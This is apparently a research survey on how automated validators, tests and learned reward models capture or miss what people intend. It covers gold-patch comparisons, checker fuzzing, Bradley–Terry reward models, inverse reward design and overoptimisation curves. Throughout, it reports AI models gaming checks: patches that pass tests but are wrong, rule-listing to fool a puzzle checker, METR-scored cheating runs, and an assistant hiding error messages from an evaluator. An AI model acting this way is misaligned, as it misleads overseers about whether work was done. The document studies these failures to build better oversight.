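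| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differs from the gold patch | Tasks where it differs on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is closer to a failure of intent, since a patch can differ from the maintainers' fix on some obscure input and still be a good alternative. The bottom row is closer to the position of a generator in training, which has no access to the gold patch. In that column and row, the tests accept a wrong repair on about one task in ten, with wide uncertainty because all 49 tasks come from two projects. The difference between the two attackers matters more for the future, because the more capable model found false acceptances on more than twice as many tasks with the same tests.

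To find out what code generators do when they aren't told to cheat, Rajan examined 873 patches that had entered a public training set for a coding model by passing their tests. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference fix on a case the issue described. A language model reviewed the differences, judged many of them harmless, and classed 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong fixes. Combining its review with a second model's gives a figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on the method. In two other training sets, the figure was 5.4% and 2.3%. Some of these patches handled only the exact value that the test used. The differences in behaviour were found by running the code, but no person labelled any of the cases, so the percentages of wrong fixes depend on the judgement of language models.

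Estimates for current systems differ much more. Among 1,344 passing patches by top models on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. TestJack, a separate auditing system, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on the same benchmark. The two studies used different attempts and different standards of proof. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed that it was wrong, so 0.9% is a lower bound. No one has yet established where the true rate falls between the two figures.

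Tests also reject good work. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, by Rajan's account, found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also audited a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. A generator that trains on a task whose tests reject correct solutions learns to match details that aren't in the issue, or learns nothing because every attempt fails.

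### Checks on a property that stands in for the goal

Some validators test a property that usually accompanies success, because success is hard to test. A simple example is an answer checker that looks for the right number somewhere in a response. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tried to find validators' weaknesses before training by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. Ray built checkers for arithmetic answers, structured commands to software tools, and small programs, gave them common bugs, and paired each with a stricter version.

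The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs, while the stricter checkers accepted none. Ray designed these inputs to trigger the bugs, so the rates don't show how often checkers in real use go wrong. The optimization experiments are more informative. A simple search that kept and varied whatever scored well against the buggy arithmetic checker reached an average reward of 0.97, but only 15% of its answers satisfied the strict checker. A search that chose from a fixed pool of response templates, guided only by the reward, found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 runs. A generator can find such a bug without understanding the checker or seeing its code, as long as it happens a few times to produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

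Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source checker. It accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had classed as wrong, all of them responses that mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer. Whether those ten are errors depends on what the developer wanted from a response. Ray's strict checker builds in one decision about that, and math-verify builds in another. (Rule-based mathematics checkers more often err the other way and reject correct answers in an unexpected format.)

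Language models trained in the ordinary way show the same behaviour on harder problems. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule that explains the labels, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the rule labelled every train in the example correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one, which explains nothing and doesn't help label a new train. Some answers did this openly, while others had the form of a general rule but picked out the trains by the names of their individual cars.

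Only the models trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Olmo 3) produced such lists of labels. They did so regularly, and Gupta and Joshi report that one model did so on up to 74% of hard tasks. Of the lists, 40 came from the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 from the ten harder ones, which fits the idea that shortcuts gain an advantage over honest attempts as tasks get harder. GPT-5-mini also listed labels more often at higher reasoning effort, with 0 cases at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

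Those models differ in many ways besides their training, so the comparison alone would be weak evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model with the same procedure but different checkers. With the original checker, a gap between the reward and the share of real rules opened midway through training and kept widening. The other checker gave every train and car a new name and then tested the same rule again, so that real rules still passed but lists of names failed. With this checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the checker caused the behaviour, though it comes from a single kind of puzzle.

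### The same runs with and without cheating

In these studies, researchers could usually determine afterwards which outputs were wrong. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to decide this in order to calculate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some runs that the automatic scoring accepted. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

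METR does not treat its June figures as robust, and the larger one in particular should not be read as a measure of ability. But both calculations use the same model, tasks and runs, and the results differ by a factor of more than 20. The whole difference comes from asking whether the people who set the tasks would have accepted how the model completed them. A pass from the scoring program doesn't show whether they would, so somebody has to compare what the model did with what the task was for.

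### What a repair needs to know

Developers have repaired many of these specifications, so one could argue that the faults are all particular to them and that the remedy is to write better ones. The strength of that argument depends on where developers got the information for each repair.

Some repairs needed no information about intent. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean allowed one of its proof-search commands to report success although the kernel had never checked the result. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, to this bug. Lean's developers fixed it, and the Lean community has since released a stricter evaluation tool that limits which axioms a proof may use. Ma and colleagues' comparison of the submitted contract with the original is the same kind of repair. All of these repairs make sure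 that the check runs as designed and against the right text, without changing S(x).

Changing the specification S(x) is harder to automate. A program can prove that a formal theorem is false or that its hypotheses are contradictory, which is enough reason to discard it, but it cannot determine which hypothesis the original problem contained. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use language models to look for mismatches between the formal theorem and the original problem, and they want a person to confirm what the models find.

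The repair of the Dafny tasks worked the same way. A language model compared each task's plain-language description with its contract and rated how faithful the contract was, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed the filter, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS, the source of the original run. Training on the filtered tasks raised held-out reward from 0.3% to a peak of 24.7%, before it fell to 9.7%. The difference from 58.1% doesn't measure the earlier cheating, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new run used a different mix of sources. The filter discarded suspect contracts rather than correcting them, based on a model's estimate of what each task's author had wanted.

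The renaming test in the train puzzles is a much cleaner success. It is an ordinary program that runs without any estimate of intent, and it removed the incentive to list names. Helff and colleagues could write it because they knew something the old checker did not encode, that a useful rule cannot depend on the trains' names. The test checks only for that dependence, so a rule that memorised each train's combination of colours and lengths would still pass, although nobody would call it a general explanation.

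Rajan measured how well language models repair software tests. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the gold patch, which is the maintainers' own fix. In a run that didn't check new tests against the gold patch, a language model judge reported that they had repaired 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only 1. A later version of the procedure, which requires every new test to pass on the gold patch and fail on the wrong patch, produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set.

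That procedure depends on a reference fix as a record of what the maintainers wanted, which exists for old issues but not for requests that nobody has fulfilled yet. Even an existing reference may not match the request. In 15 of the cases that Rajan's reviewing model labeled harmless, the generator's patch followed the written issue more closely than the reference did.

A thorough repair may not last either. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version, with at most two attempts each, and found wrong patches that passed on 23 of them. Each of those 23 tasks now has another test that blocks the patch he found, but it may not block wrong patches that nobody has tried. The Qwen Team has also had to repair its training tasks repeatedly.

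Good specifications exist. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where programs grade scientific results such as fitted parameters, an AI agent told to look for weaknesses passed none of 61 tasks, with an hour for each. Rajan then took correct results for 40 of the tasks, damaged them in known ways and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted something they should have rejected, and four of those were easy to fix. The fifth accepts a map of magnetic susceptibility even when every value is 34% too high. The right limit depends on how far a method of this type may reasonably underestimate the true values, and someone who knows what the map is for has to decide that.

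## How a validator learns what people meant

People can often recognise a good output without being able to define one. If nobody can write down the right limit for a map of magnetic susceptibility, for example, a developer can show specialists pairs of maps, ask which is better, and train a network to predict their answers. A validator built this way depends on how much people's judgements reveal about what they want.

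### Scores from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the method that most reward models still follow. The goal was to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them a score to maximise. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. For each pair, they chose the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and the experiments with real people took between half an hour and five hours of the contractors' time. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a formula.

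For a language model, the two clips become two responses, A and B, to the same request. The reward model gives each response a score r and predicts people's choices from the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model (1952), where σ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that people will prefer A 50% of the time. If A scores 1 point higher, the prediction is 73%, rising to 88% for 2 points and 95% for 3. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

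The network starts with arbitrary scores and learns from its errors. When a person chooses A over B, the loss for that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

and training changes the network so that the total loss falls. Suppose r(A) is currently 1 higher than r(B). If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap with a force of 0.27, the probability that the model had given to the other answer. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a force of 0.73. When 73 people in 100 choose A, the two forces cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. Because the network computes r from the response itself, it can then score responses that nobody has compared.

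*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) still uses the same formula and loss, applied to self-driving cars. Annotators chose which of two driving sequences was more ethically appropriate.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves those differences unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. If people only compare responses to the same request, the zero point can also differ between requests. A reward model can therefore rank ten sorted customer lists without indicating whether any of them is good enough. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, but a company that wants to use the score to decide which outputs to accept has to find a cut-off from other data, such as outright acceptances and rejections.

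A score also doesn't distinguish hesitation from disagreement. When four in five users want surname order, as in the earlier example, the model learns a gap of about 1.39 between the scores for surname order and first-name order. It would learn the same gap if each user barely cared and picked surname order four times in five, so the score alone doesn't show whether the system should ask.

People also make mistakes. Under the plain formula, a response that scores 10 lower than its rival should win about once in 22,000 comparisons, so one careless click can badly distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives the lower-scoring response at least a 5% chance of winning, however large the gap. This assumption accounts for slips of attention but not for consistent errors, such as a habit of preferring the more confident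 answer, which the network will learn as though it were something people want. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, uses the Bradley–Terry model without any information about the teacher's biases and acknowledges that this could lead to poor inferences about preferences.

### LLM judges

A reward model learns about people from comparisons that someone has to collect, but an LLM judge can start without any. The developer writes a prompt that contains the request, the output and a question, such as whether the output would satisfy the person who asked, and the judge returns a verdict or a score. It can do this because its initial training, or *pretraining*, included a lot of text in which people ask for things, complain about what they got and explain why. If the prompt shows that the office is in Stockholm, the judge may well treat Öberg after Zimmer as the correct alphabetical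 order, even though nobody wrote a rule about it.

The developer can give the validator written criteria, examples of good verdicts, or a record of what someone wanted in a similar case. For example, the Qwen Team's judges use written criteria to score web pages on functional correctness, visual quality, layout and ease of use. One version operates the page in a live browser before scoring it.

*The Verification Horizon* measures how much such additions help. The Qwen Team built a judge that reads a programming task, explores the project and its tests, and decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The judge runs three times, and a vote decides each answer. The team compared the verdicts with human annotators' labels, using *precision* (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that matched the annotators' labels) and *recall* (the share of the annotators' positive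 labels that the judge also marked positive).

| What the judge received | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Tests match: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| The task and its tests | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| The same, with examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| The same, with examples and the real fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

The second question is harder because the judge has to work out what the instruction was meant to achieve and what the tests check. Seeing the real fix, which is evidence of what the maintainers wanted, seems to help, as recall rose from 76.6% to 87.2%. But those percentages are consistent with only 47 positive cases for that question, so the gain would be five tasks. The judge also became stricter about clarity and marked as unclear more of the instructions that people had found clear.

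A prompted judge relies on general knowledge about people, which may not fit the person who made the request. The Qwen Team therefore also collects signals from users, including written corrections and behaviour after they receive an output. It considers these signals the most faithful evidence available because they come from the person who has the intent. Training on these signals raised the score on one of the team's benchmarks by 13.3 percentage points, but the benchmark is private, so outsiders cannot check what the gain consists of.

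### Treating a stated objective as evidence

Even a badly written specification is evidence of what its writer meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward does not mention lava. When the robot meets lava, it will drive through it if it takes her reward literally.

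Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the stated reward as an observation about the intended one. Write w̃ for the reward that Alice stated, w* for the one she intended, and M̃ for the environment that she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to state w̃ if it would lead to good results in M̃:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average amount of intended reward that a robot pursuing w̃ would earn in M̃, and β expresses how careful a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

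P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*)

Suppose the robot considers two intentions, one in which lava is harmless and one in which it is disastrous. Alice's environment contains no lava, so her stated reward produces the same journeys there, and the same V, under both. Her silence about lava is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind it, and both intentions remain as probable as they were before she wrote the reward.

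The same reasoning applies to the sorting specification. Someone who writes that the output must be in increasing order is thinking of programs that rearrange a list. Those programs all keep every record, so a clause requiring this would rule none of them out, and its absence is no reason to think the person would accept an empty list.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand one another. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The listener considers what the speaker could have said in that situation, just as the robot considers what Alice could have written.

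The robot still has to act on its uncertainty. If lava is equally likely to be very good or very bad, the two average out to zero, and a robot that maximises the average would take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose the path with the best worst-case result across the plausible intentions. In simple grid worlds, this robot reliably avoided lava that its stated reward did not penalise. In a harder version, the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It still avoided lava when the stated reward was a formula over those readings, but it did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had been trained only on dirt, grass and target.

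The same caution would make the robot avoid something unfamiliar but valuable, such as a pot of gold. The researchers chose or generated the stated rewards themselves, so the experiments do not show how well the assumption fits real designers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, lists what the inference takes as known: the stated reward, the alternatives the designer could have chosen, and how the robot would behave under the stated reward.

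More statements from the same designer can narrow the possibilities. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method multiplies the evidence from all of them. Multiplying is valid only if the written rewards are independent given the true reward. A designer who misjudges how the robot trades distance against grass will probably do so in every environment, and the calculation will then count one misunderstanding several times.

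### What behaviour cannot reveal

Reward models and inverse reward design both work backwards from what people did to what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a limit on all inferences of this kind. They describe a person with two components. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns wants into actions, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, the policy π:

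π = p(R)

Recovering R from π is like recovering two numbers from their product. If the product is 12, the numbers could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

Take an office manager who accepts every complete customer list and rejects every list with a customer missing. Let R give 1 point for accepting a complete list or rejecting an incomplete one, and 0 points for the opposite choices. Three quite different people would behave as she does:

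| The manager | Points for accepting a complete list | Points for rejecting it | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with most points | Accepts |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with fewest points | Accepts |
| Indifferent, with reward 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a built-in rule and ignores the points | Accepts |

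The same applies to incomplete lists, with the actions swapped. A validator should pass complete lists to serve the first manager and lists with customers missing to serve the second. For the third, it doesn't matter which lists it passes.

Watching the manager for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows her complete policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up. Every reward function fits that policy if paired with a suitable planner, since a planner may ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the observations makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

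Preferring simple explanations cannot exclude any of the three in the table, even the anti-rational manager, which seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running any planner on its reward yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself. All three explanations come close to that minimum, because one can build each from the policy with a few extra instructions, such as "give 1 point to whatever the policy does, then take the action with most points".

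Even when an explanation of a person's behavior is correct, another explanation of about the same length fits that behavior too, because adding two minus signs to a program barely lengthens it. Negating both the true reward and the true planner describes a person who wants the exact opposite and completely fails to get it.

The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the ones in the table. Their evidence is that human error is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner has to reproduce such details and classify them as errors. The point about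 the two minus signs holds even if the conjecture is wrong.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Nobody who met the office manager would suspect her of wanting customers to disappear. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about one another that they cannot have learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest.

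The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption that people choose the option with the higher reward more often. This excludes the anti-rational manager and the indifferent one before any data are collected. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier result: if people choose as the model describes and see everything that matters, their choice probabilities determine the value of every course of events, up to one constant added to all of them. This follows because σ can be inverted, so a preference rate of 73% always corresponds to a difference in value of 1.

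Because the method assumes that reviewers' errors are random, it treats any consistent error as a preference. If reviewers regularly overlook missing records in long lists, the reward model will learn to penalize missing records less when lists are long.

What people say is also good evidence of what they meant, but to use it a validator has to assume that people mostly say what they mean and know what they want. The manager can say that she rejected a list because three customers were missing, and language models learn from text full of such explanations. But speaking is a kind of behaviour, so the theorem covers it too. An anti-rational manager who wanted customers to disappear would say the same sentence, because it would be the least helpful thing for her to say.

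The reply depends on people being sincere and knowing what they want, a modest assumption that we make in every ordinary conversation. This assumption is enough to settle whether the manager wants complete or incomplete lists. It is less reliable for finer questions, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

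A language model that has learned from human answers may predict what a person would say instead of reporting its own conclusion. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post based on work with Paul Christiano, compares two idealised networks with the same model of the world. One translates its conclusions into answers, while the other predicts what a person would answer. They agree wherever people answer correctly, so training data made of correct human answers cannot distinguish them. If asked whether a program does what its user wanted, the first would report its own conclusion and the second would report what a person would think, including any mistakes.

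Simplicity may not favour the honest network either. The imitating network can treat the question as a string of characters that a person responds to, so it doesn't need its own way of understanding the question. The author thinks it very plausible that the honest network could reuse the knowledge of language in its model of people, which would remove the imitator's advantage. But if that model also includes people's biases, the simplest way of reusing it might copy them too. These arguments are about idealised networks and have no experiments behind them, and researchers still disagree about whether real language models' knowledge of human values is good enough in practice.

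### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Behaviour can be ambiguous even when a person makes no mistakes, because it depends on their beliefs as well as their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only an unlikely pair of tens could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. Calling makes sense if she wants his money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. It also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

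People who evaluate AI systems are often at risk of holding false beliefs. Lang and colleagues describe an AI assistant that installs software by running commands and can hide error messages. The evaluator sees the log but not the computer. If the log shows no errors, the installation may have succeeded, or it may have failed and the assistant hid the error message.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 2 and a failed one −2. An evaluator who sees a clean log thinks success is 75% likely, so they value that log at 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. The assistant can also print a long log that proves the installation worked, but the wasted reading time subtracts 0.5.

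| What happened | What the evaluator sees | Real value | Value in the evaluator's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation works | Clean log | 2 | 1 |
| Installation works, with a long proof | Long log | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Installation fails, error shown | Error message | −2 | −2 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | Clean log | −2 | 1 |

The two failures are equally bad, so an evaluator who saw everything would choose each one 50% of the time. This evaluator prefers the hidden failure 95% of the time, because the difference in the last column is 3. The standard method attributes that preference to what the assistant did, but it came from what the evaluator inferred from the log. The reward model therefore learns to score a failure higher when the error is hidden. It also learns to score the long log above the clean one, even though the clean log comes with the better result.

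Lang and colleagues prove that this happens in general when what the evaluator sees depends only on what occurred. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns how good events look to the evaluator, including any false impressions. Training a generator on its scores encourages the generator to exaggerate its success, to spend effort on making a good impression, or both.

In an early experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball. A second camera might have solved that problem. Showing evaluators everything is harder when an AI agent has changed thousands of lines of code, and even someone who can read every line may not understand them.

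### Using a model of the evaluator's beliefs

If a validator knew that the evaluators believed the robot had grasped the ball, it could credit their approval to grasping. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea. They assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of *features*, such as whether code is valid or contains a security hole, and that each feature adds to or subtracts from its value. They then write two equations:

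real value of an output = Σ (strength of feature i in the output) × Rᵢ

evaluator's rating = Σ (strength of feature i that the evaluator believes is there) × Rᵢ

The weight Rᵢ is how much the evaluator likes feature i, and it is the same in both equations. Given what the evaluator believed about each output, the validator can solve the second equation for the weights and use them in the first.

In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons:

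| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 give two equations for two weights, which are 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how Alice would rate any story. Knowledge of people in general can also replace some ratings. If we knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to exactly the same degree, the validator could do without story 3.

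In a second example, a person rates several pieces of code and does not notice that one contains a security hole. Since they never believe any of the code has a hole, their ratings contain no information about how much they would dislike one, so a validator that rewards security holes would fit all the ratings perfectly.

Suppose the evaluator also rates a piece of code whose security hole they do notice. They give it −6, and they give the code with the unnoticed hole 4. If validity is the only other feature that affects either rating, and both pieces are valid, the weight for validity must be 4 and the weight for a security hole −10. The validator can then correct the rating of the code with the unnoticed hole from 4 to −6. So evaluators don't have to notice every problem, as long as they notice each kind of problem some of the time.

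Lang and Forré call a model of beliefs *complete* if it leaves no uncertainty about the real values. A model is guaranteed to be complete if one can build the true features of every possible output by adding and subtracting combinations of features that evaluators sometimes believe they see. A problem that no evaluator recognises violates this condition, unless the validator knows something else about the weights.

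The condition also requires the validator to know what the evaluator believed and which features are really present. Someone who knows that a piece of code has a hidden security hole could just reject it. Lang and Forré propose getting both kinds of knowledge from a very capable language model. Its internal activity would serve as the list of features, on the hypothesis that human concepts correspond to simple combinations of that activity. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

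The proposal describes this as its most speculative part and does not test it. A model may imitate a person's answers without its internal activity resembling the person's beliefs. The theory also assumes that evaluators give exact ratings. If they only compare pairs, the Bradley–Terry scores again have no fixed zero point, which can distort the values when the validator moves from believed features to real ones.

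One version would be easy to try if the evaluator's only disadvantage is missing information. The developer can train the reward model on exactly what the evaluator saw and give it the full record only when it scores new outputs. In the installation example, the reward model would learn from the logs and never associate a hidden failure with approval. We don't know whether it would then judge the full record correctly, though Lang and colleagues found in small experiments that accounting for the evaluator's limited view can improve results.

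### Wants, beliefs and errors

A model of a person may have to represent what they want, what they believe, and how they err. Suppose the office manager accepts a list that is missing three customers. If she no longer needs those three, the validator should pass similar lists. If she thinks the list is complete, the validator should treat her approval as approval of a complete list. If she saw the gap and pressed the wrong button, the validator should give her answer little weight.

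A developer can sometimes find out whether the manager's answer came from a false belief or a slip. If she changes her answer after seeing a count of the missing records, she had a false belief. If she changes it when she sees the same list again with no new information, it was probably a slip.

The methods differ in which of people's wants, beliefs and errors they represent. The Bradley–Terry model represents wants as scores and errors as random noise, and assumes beliefs are accurate. Inverse reward design adds one belief, the designer's expectation about where the robot will be used. Lang and Forré represent beliefs in detail but leave out errors in the ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner can contain any belief or error, so behaviour cannot determine the planner.

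Consistent errors are the hardest to identify, because people keep making them even when they have more information or face the same choice again. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer who trains a validator on such choices has to decide whether the original answers were preferences or mistakes, and cannot settle this by collecting more answers of the same kind.

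## How a generator comes to exploit a learned validator

A learned validator picks up people's consistent errors along with what they want, and it also makes errors on outputs unlike any in its training data. These errors may do little harm when the validator only scores what a generator produces, but they matter much more when someone uses the scores to choose between outputs or to train the generator to score higher. Both uses favor outputs with high scores, and an output can score high because it is good or because the validator overrates it.

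### What selection finds

Suppose 30% of a generator's outputs are good, and the validator gives them a score of 8. Nearly all the rest are mediocre and get 4. One output in a thousand is worthless, but the validator wrongly gives it 10. Someone asks for several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n* selection.

| Outputs to choose from | Average score of the chosen output | Chance that it is good | Chance that it is worthless |
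|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 96% | 1% |
| 100 | 8.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 9.3 | 37% | 63% |

The chance of getting a good output peaks at about 98%, when there are 16 or 17 outputs to choose from. By then at least one is almost always good, so adding more mainly raises the chance that one will fall in the blind spot. The average score keeps rising throughout the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

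When the validator only accepts or rejects, the share of accepted outputs that are correct again depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose the validator accepts 90% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones. If one output in ten is correct, 83% of the accepted outputs are correct. If only one in a hundred is correct, that share falls to 31%, because out of a thousand outputs, 9 correct ones and about 20 wrong ones pass.

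Suppose the developer trains the generator to reproduce the accepted outputs from that harder case, so that 31% of its new outputs are correct, and runs the validator again. If the validator's errors are random, it again accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 2% of the wrong ones, and 95% of what passes is correct. But with the same initial error rates, the wrong outputs that passed may instead share a feature that the validator always accepts, and the generator may have learned to reproduce it. In that case, all the new wrong outputs pass, and the correct share of accepted outputs falls to 29%, then to 27% after another round.

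### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Using human judges would have required a very large number of judgements, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained other reward models, the proxies, to predict the gold model's preference labels. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the outputs.

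The amount of optimisation is the *KL divergence* between the new generator π and the one it started from, π₀:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π

It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the generator concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for a choice of ten outputs, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed two simple curves:

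best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting generator. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model, including its size. In both formulas, the α term is larger at first, but the β term eventually outweighs it.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n selection (values chosen only for illustration), the gold reward is highest at d = α/2β = 2, which means choosing from about 147 outputs. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, which would take about 24 million outputs. Few people will generate that many, so the computation required limits the damage. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because every training step can move the generator further. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at d ≈ 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4, and returns to its starting level at a KL divergence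 of about 55.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train a generator directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, measured by GPT-4's choices between responses, rose and then fell in the same way. So the problem does not require a separate scoring network. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, did about as well as the formula. The peak is therefore better established than the exact shape of the decline. Correcting for response length, which such training often exaggerates, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

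The curves don't show how many more comparisons a developer would need to move the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

These experiments also treat a network's verdict as the truth, and a trained generator may fool that network too. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Liu and colleagues in which generators were trained against judges that reason before answering. The generators' outputs also fooled the gold judge, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. In such a case, the gold reward would keep rising, so plotting it would not reveal the problem.

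### Rare but enormous errors

Developers often limit training by penalizing KL divergence, hoping to stop near the peak. Whether this works depends on how large the validator's rarest errors are.

Suppose a generator behaves as before, except that with a small probability ε it produces an output that the validator overrates by at least t. If a fraction p(t) of its original outputs were overrated by that much, the change raises the average score by about εt and adds at most ε × log(1/p(t)) to the KL divergence.

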